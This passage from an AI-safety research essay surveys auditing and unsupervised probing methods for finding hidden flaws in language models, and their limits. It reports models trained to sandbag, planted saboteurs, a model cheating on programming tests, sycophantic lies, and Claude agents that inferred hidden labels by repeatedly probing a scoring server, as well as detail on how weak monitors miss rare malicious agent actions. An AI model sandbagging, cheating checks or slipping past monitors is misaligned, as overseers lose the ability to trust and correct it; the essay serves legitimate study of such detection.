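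*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Some sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and the others were harmless but had odd habits that could cause false alarms. The searchers knew what kind of flaw to look for, but not which models had it. After 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed a sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones.

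They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. That correct answer is a label, so the most effective tool in this game relied on supervision. The researchers tried SAEs only afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the project, mentions suspicious features related to errors and refusal, but adds that the quick search was perhaps too open to personal interpretation.

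Searching is much easier when the model hasn't been trained to conceal its aims. In a blind audit of five such models, which Anthropic reported in January 2026, a person working with an AI agent found all three planted saboteurs and raised no false alarms. One model wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

AuditBench makes such tests repeatable. It has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways, and most rarely admit to their behaviour when asked. An AI agent is told that a model has a planted behaviour, investigates it, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Steering with an honesty vector lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because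 the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

SAEs helped little overall. They helped most with a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, but three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competition problems, but the agents still asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Even when an SAE finds a relevant concept, someone has to guess what it means for the model's behaviour.

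### From planted flaws to unplanned ones

Researchers plant flaws so that they know what a search should find, since the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject. The average change in activations on the first few words of unrelated web text revealed the subject. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

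*How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to measure the problem by scoring models with planted flaws, partly on how easily someone could read the purpose of the training from such traces. This helps rule out flaws that are too easy to find, but it assumes that a realistic flawed model has activations much like those of the original, which nobody can confirm for failures that haven't been found.

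Choosing which models with planted flaws to test can also favour obvious flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept those that showed their flaw on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Seven passed, and the paper's detection method worked on all seven. The screening is sensible because a test needs a flaw that is present, but it requires prompts written by someone who knows the flaw, and it excludes weak or rare behaviour.

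Planted flaws can also be harder to find than unplanned ones. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained sandbagging in directly, which may hide it better than if it had arisen by accident. A model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the search. Success rates on planted flaws could therefore overstate or understate success on unplanned ones, and we can't tell which from these tests.

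Another limitation is that AuditBench counts a guess as right only if it matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may have faults of its own. An agent that found one of those would be marked wrong, even though an auditor would want it found.

Anthropic has some evidence from outside such games. One of its agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning, without a specified target. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. People had to read many transcripts to decide which ones mattered. Nobody can say how many unplanned behaviours the agent missed, because there is no list to check against.

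## What happens when the convenient conditions are removed

Researchers cannot count the unplanned failures that a method misses, but they can take tasks with known answers and make them less convenient. Canavan and colleagues did this for methods meant to get true answers out of a base model. They argue that standard test sets usually have three properties that real problems may lack:

- No other feature of the data is more salient to the model than truth.
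- The training examples are balanced between true and false.
- Every question has an answer that the model can give.

For each property, they built datasets that lack it, and no method did reliably well on any of the three kinds.

### The methods

Some methods used only unlabelled examples of the task. Others relied on easy-to-hard generalization, training on easy labelled examples in the hope that the result works on hard unlabelled ones. The easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another.

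| Method | What it uses besides the question |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Nothing |
| Prompt with random labels | Example items with labels assigned at random |
| Bootstrapping | Example items with the model's own earlier labels |
| Random probe | Nothing |
| CCS or PCA probe | Unlabelled items |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled number comparisons |
| Mixed probe | CCS loss on unlabelled items, plus an ordinary loss on labelled number comparisons |
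| Ensemble | A weighted sum of 128 or 256 random or PCA directions |

Canavan and colleagues also measured upper limits by using true labels for the task itself in prompts and probes. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which judged each claim without writing out any reasoning. Both models are old, so the exact scores matter less than which conditions lowered them.

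### When another feature is more salient than truth

In the simplest test, the model saw a GSM8K maths problem with one right and one wrong solution and judged which was more correct. The researchers then added a sentence in which a professor gives one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

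The researchers suspect that agreement with the professor is the most salient of these features. That is plausible, but they infer it from the same loss of accuracy it is meant to explain. One could also object, as with Alice's opinions in the earlier experiments, that trusting a professor is usually sensible. This professor was right only half the time, but without labels, nothing corrects the method for trusting him.

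LIAR, one of two other datasets with natural distractors, contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the researchers asked whether the statements were left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When they asked whether the statements were factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA directions still matched the political labels better. The easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning, even though it was trained on true and false statements about numbers.

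Ignorance alone would not make the model's answers follow political leaning. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are correct, but that would only make its answers unrelated to the factual labels.

Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapping was the only exception, but it had failed on LIAR.

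In both datasets, only the wording of the prompt indicated which feature an unsupervised method should find, and that signal was usually too weak. ICM also depends on a task sentence, but Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping instead, so their results provide no direct evidence about ICM.

### When nearly all the training data are safe

Canavan and colleagues simulated a search for rare attacks using 3,438 sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run while doing a system administrator's tasks. In about a third of them, the agent was secretly trying to download and run a dummy malware file. The researchers made training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and tested whether each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

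When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use that set. The probe reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. With balanced data, CCS reached 0.75 on the 8B model.

Even an AUROC of 0.87 is far below what a monitor would need. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of the safe sequences would catch about 23% of the malicious ones at 0.87 and about 8% at 0.75. Among 10,000 sequences of which 100 are malicious, the better detector would catch 23 attacks and raise 99 false alarms.

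The unsupervised methods did badly even on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to other salient features, such as answer length. The task may also have been easier than it should have been, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore beat chance by recognising that model's style.

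On GSM8K, CCS and PCA probes trained only on wrong solutions did about as well as those trained on balanced data, or better. This is surprising because mean normalization should remove the truth signal when the solutions are all right or all wrong. Both probes did considerably worse when trained only on right solutions, as expected.

A possible explanation is that wrong solutions range from small slips to nonsense, while correct solutions may vary less. Normalization subtracts only the average, so the differences among wrong solutions remain, and they may lie along the same direction as truth. If so, CCS can tolerate some kinds of imbalance, but safety work usually involves the less favourable kind, in which nearly all the training examples are acceptable.

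### When some questions have no answer

A trustworthy method should also report low confidence when the model has no basis for an answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about what should be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones, and intermediate scores for the political claims.

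If G stands for the scores on maths and P for the scores on politics, their measure of relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. These invented scores show how it behaves:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence in maths |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally often | Always 0 | 100% |
| +1 or −1, equally often | +1 or −1, equally often | 50% |
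| +3 or +1, equally often | −1 or −3, equally often | 10% |

Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60% on relative confidence. If the average scores on the two subjects are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the maths scores. Bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers correct. CCS mainly separated maths from politics, as in the last row of the table.

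Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that its two parts are unusually easy to tell apart. This makes the CCS result less worrying, but not the bootstrapping result. Anyone who didn't already know that the political claims have no objective answer would see confident labels in a consistent pattern, much like the labels a working method produces.

### The labels that remain in these tests

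Even this study used labels for the unsupervised probes, both to choose the sign and to find the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K.

Choosing the sign this way can only raise a probe's score, so it makes the failures more convincing. The effect of the choice of layer is less clear. The chosen layer favours CCS on maths, but another might have worked better for computer commands or political statements, so the choice could explain some of the poor results on those datasets.

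People also supplied a lot of information through the prompt for judging commands. They listed suspicious signs, including obfuscated commands, encoded text and steps that don't help with the task. They also warned that the administrator may be trying to download a malicious script, and the attacks in the data do download malicious files. The easy-to-hard probe used the model's activations on this prompt, so its AUROC of 0.87 measures how well it detects a failure that people had already described.

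### Ensembles and mixtures with easy labels

One of two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was to combine many directions, in the hope that some track truth even if the most salient one does not. In the version without labels, each new direction counts positively if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise.

The other remedy is to use the easy labelled data to exclude directions that don't track truth. The mixed probe does this by training on both kinds of data. An ensemble can do it by weighting each direction in proportion to e^(10·AUROC), with AUROC measured on the number comparisons. A direction that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5.

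These remedies sometimes helped. Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political distractor in LIAR, for example, but not the toxicity distractor in Civil Comments. Weighting a PCA ensemble by its performance on number comparisons made it worse at telling right maths solutions from wrong ones in the mixed test of maths and politics. Cluster-Norm, the earlier fix for distractors, made no noticeable difference to CCS or PCA when the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

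There are two reasons to expect only partial success. Voting favours whatever most of the directions share, which may be a distractor. The easy labels can exclude only distractors that give wrong answers on the easy data. Number comparisons contain no professors or politicians, so a direction that mixes truth with deference or political leaning can classify them perfectly.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning methods, which might do better. They suggest rebalancing a lopsided training set with a rough classifier, but warn that a more salient feature could mislead the classifier too.

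### The argument about unknown failures

These results bear on a more general argument about failures that nobody has thought of:

1. People choose a method's prompts, data and settings by how well it works on cases they know.
2. Success on those cases shows that the target was salient there.
3. A new failure may be rare, less salient, or unlike anything in the prompts.
4. Without labels, nobody notices when the method misses it.

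If all four steps hold, a good record on known cases is little reassurance about unknown failures.

Researchers tune methods on known cases, and AI agents can now do so far more intensively. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on true labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and one of their methods, built around CCS, reached 0.93.

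Each score the agents received revealed a little about the hidden labels. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best-scoring one. Others changed their prediction for a single example and checked whether the score rose, which gave them that example's label. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect this happened because they didn't get a strong enough signal from the base model, not because the method is fundamentally limited.

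A method tuned on one kind of data can still work on others. The agents' best method, developed on chat data, also worked on maths and coding after the researchers adjusted its settings. A second method worked on maths but not on coding. So the tuning step of the argument is sound, but it justifies testing a method on new data rather than dismissing it.

The claim about salience is strongest for methods such as CCS, whose loss fits any yes-or-no feature equally well. Many methods that found correct answers in GSM8K found political leaning in LIAR when applied to the same 8-billion-parameter model, so success on GSM8K did not predict what they would find in LIAR. Truth may still stand out in most datasets.

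A new failure may be rare or unlike the prompts, and the important question is how often this prevents label-free methods from finding it. Wen and colleagues applied ICM to poems about the sun and showed that a target can be impossible to find if the model does not connect it with the prompt. But a probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" detected a sleeper agent's insecure code, even though neither of the probe's two training texts mentioned code. Tests with planted flaws can't settle how often natural failures would be missed, because the model may represent one kind more strongly than the other.

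### Whether anyone would notice

Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could measure the method's accuracy on such cases, so its inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

The obvious warning signs that don't require labels are unreliable. For example, teams could check a method's confidence, but bootstrapping was confident about political claims that have no right answer.

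When Mahbub and colleagues added a few real survey answers to ICM, its labels became more accurate but less coherent, so someone choosing by coherence would have kept the less accurate labels.

Agreement between methods is better evidence if the methods fail for different reasons. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that this is easy to misjudge. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Several probes that read the same layer of the same model on the same prompts have a similar problem.

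*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends occasional checks that stay outside the training process, such as running code, using a fixed judge from another model family, or having experts audit a sample. These checks would reveal some failures without requiring a label for every example. But random audits usually miss rare failures. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an audit of 300 actions has about a 3% chance of including a harmful one, and the auditor still has to recognise it.

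A separate judge can also lack the relevant information. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a language model that reads the transcript was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench, a set of lie-detection tests, but it could not detect lies in the part where the truth depends on what the lying model knows. So a failure can be detected, but the checks that would reveal it reintroduce human labels or depend on another model's judgment.

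### Whether supervision on easy cases carries over

One reply to the whole argument is to use labels openly where people can supply them and rely on generalization for the rest. The 0.87 on malicious commands supports this approach, since the probe had learned only from number comparisons, but the LIAR result counts against it because the same kind of probe tracked political leaning. Other recent evidence is also mixed.

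Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far the benefit of easy examples reaches. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. In the formula they used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 succeeds 73% of the time. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. As the gap widened, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but got much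 worse from about the middle of the range.

This is weaker evidence against easy-to-hard generalization in alignment than it may seem. The groups were small, with only about 117 questions each for one benchmark. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, so training on easy examples could elicit less from them than from a base model. The researchers used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on problems such as planning, and ordinary fine-tuning was the only one that did not improve results on hard problems after training on easy ones. Transferring a procedure to a different representation was more difficult than transferring it to harder problems.

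Kordi and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of what is difficult for a model. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on another set of maths problems. Alignment researchers would choose easy cases because people can check them, so those cases may not be easy for the model, and the remaining cases may differ from them in more than difficulty.

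A change in the kind of case seems to matter more for truth probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used labels to train probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

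When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of data together, including sycophantic lies, it did well on all of them. The model had a direction that worked for every kind, but finding it required labelled examples of sycophancy. Training the model to be an assistant made probes trained on other kinds of truth worse at detecting sycophantic lies. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that carries over to a new kind of lie in one model may therefore not do so after the model is trained further.

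Ying and colleagues predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer, by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new kind of data. This comparison helps explain why transfer fails, but a team can't use it to anticipate an unknown failure, because training the second probe requires labelled examples of that failure.

Choosing the easy examples carefully can help a great deal. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues learned only from simple facts about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. In a third of its examples, the model had to answer wrongly to obey. An earlier probe used the same kind of chat format and two of the same three topics, but had no such examples. When truth conflicted with obedience, the earlier probe scored 0.105 and the new one scored 1.000. In the harder role-play test, the earlier probe scored 0.885 and the new one 0.976.

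The role-play result is more informative because the new probe had seen no role-play in training. It suggests that removing a known distractor from easy data can improve a probe in situations the data do not cover, although the researchers first had to suspect the distractor. A probe trained on easy labels is most likely to work on a new failure when the model represents that failure similarly to known ones, and a team cannot check this without examples of the new failure.

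Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers can't directly measure generalization to a task they can't judge. Researchers would need either a theory good enough to predict it or better ways to judge the task, such as splitting it into parts that people can check. To develop both, the team proposes practising on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on research questions whose answers appeared after a model's training data ended. Researchers could then hide the answers while building their method and use them only for the final test.
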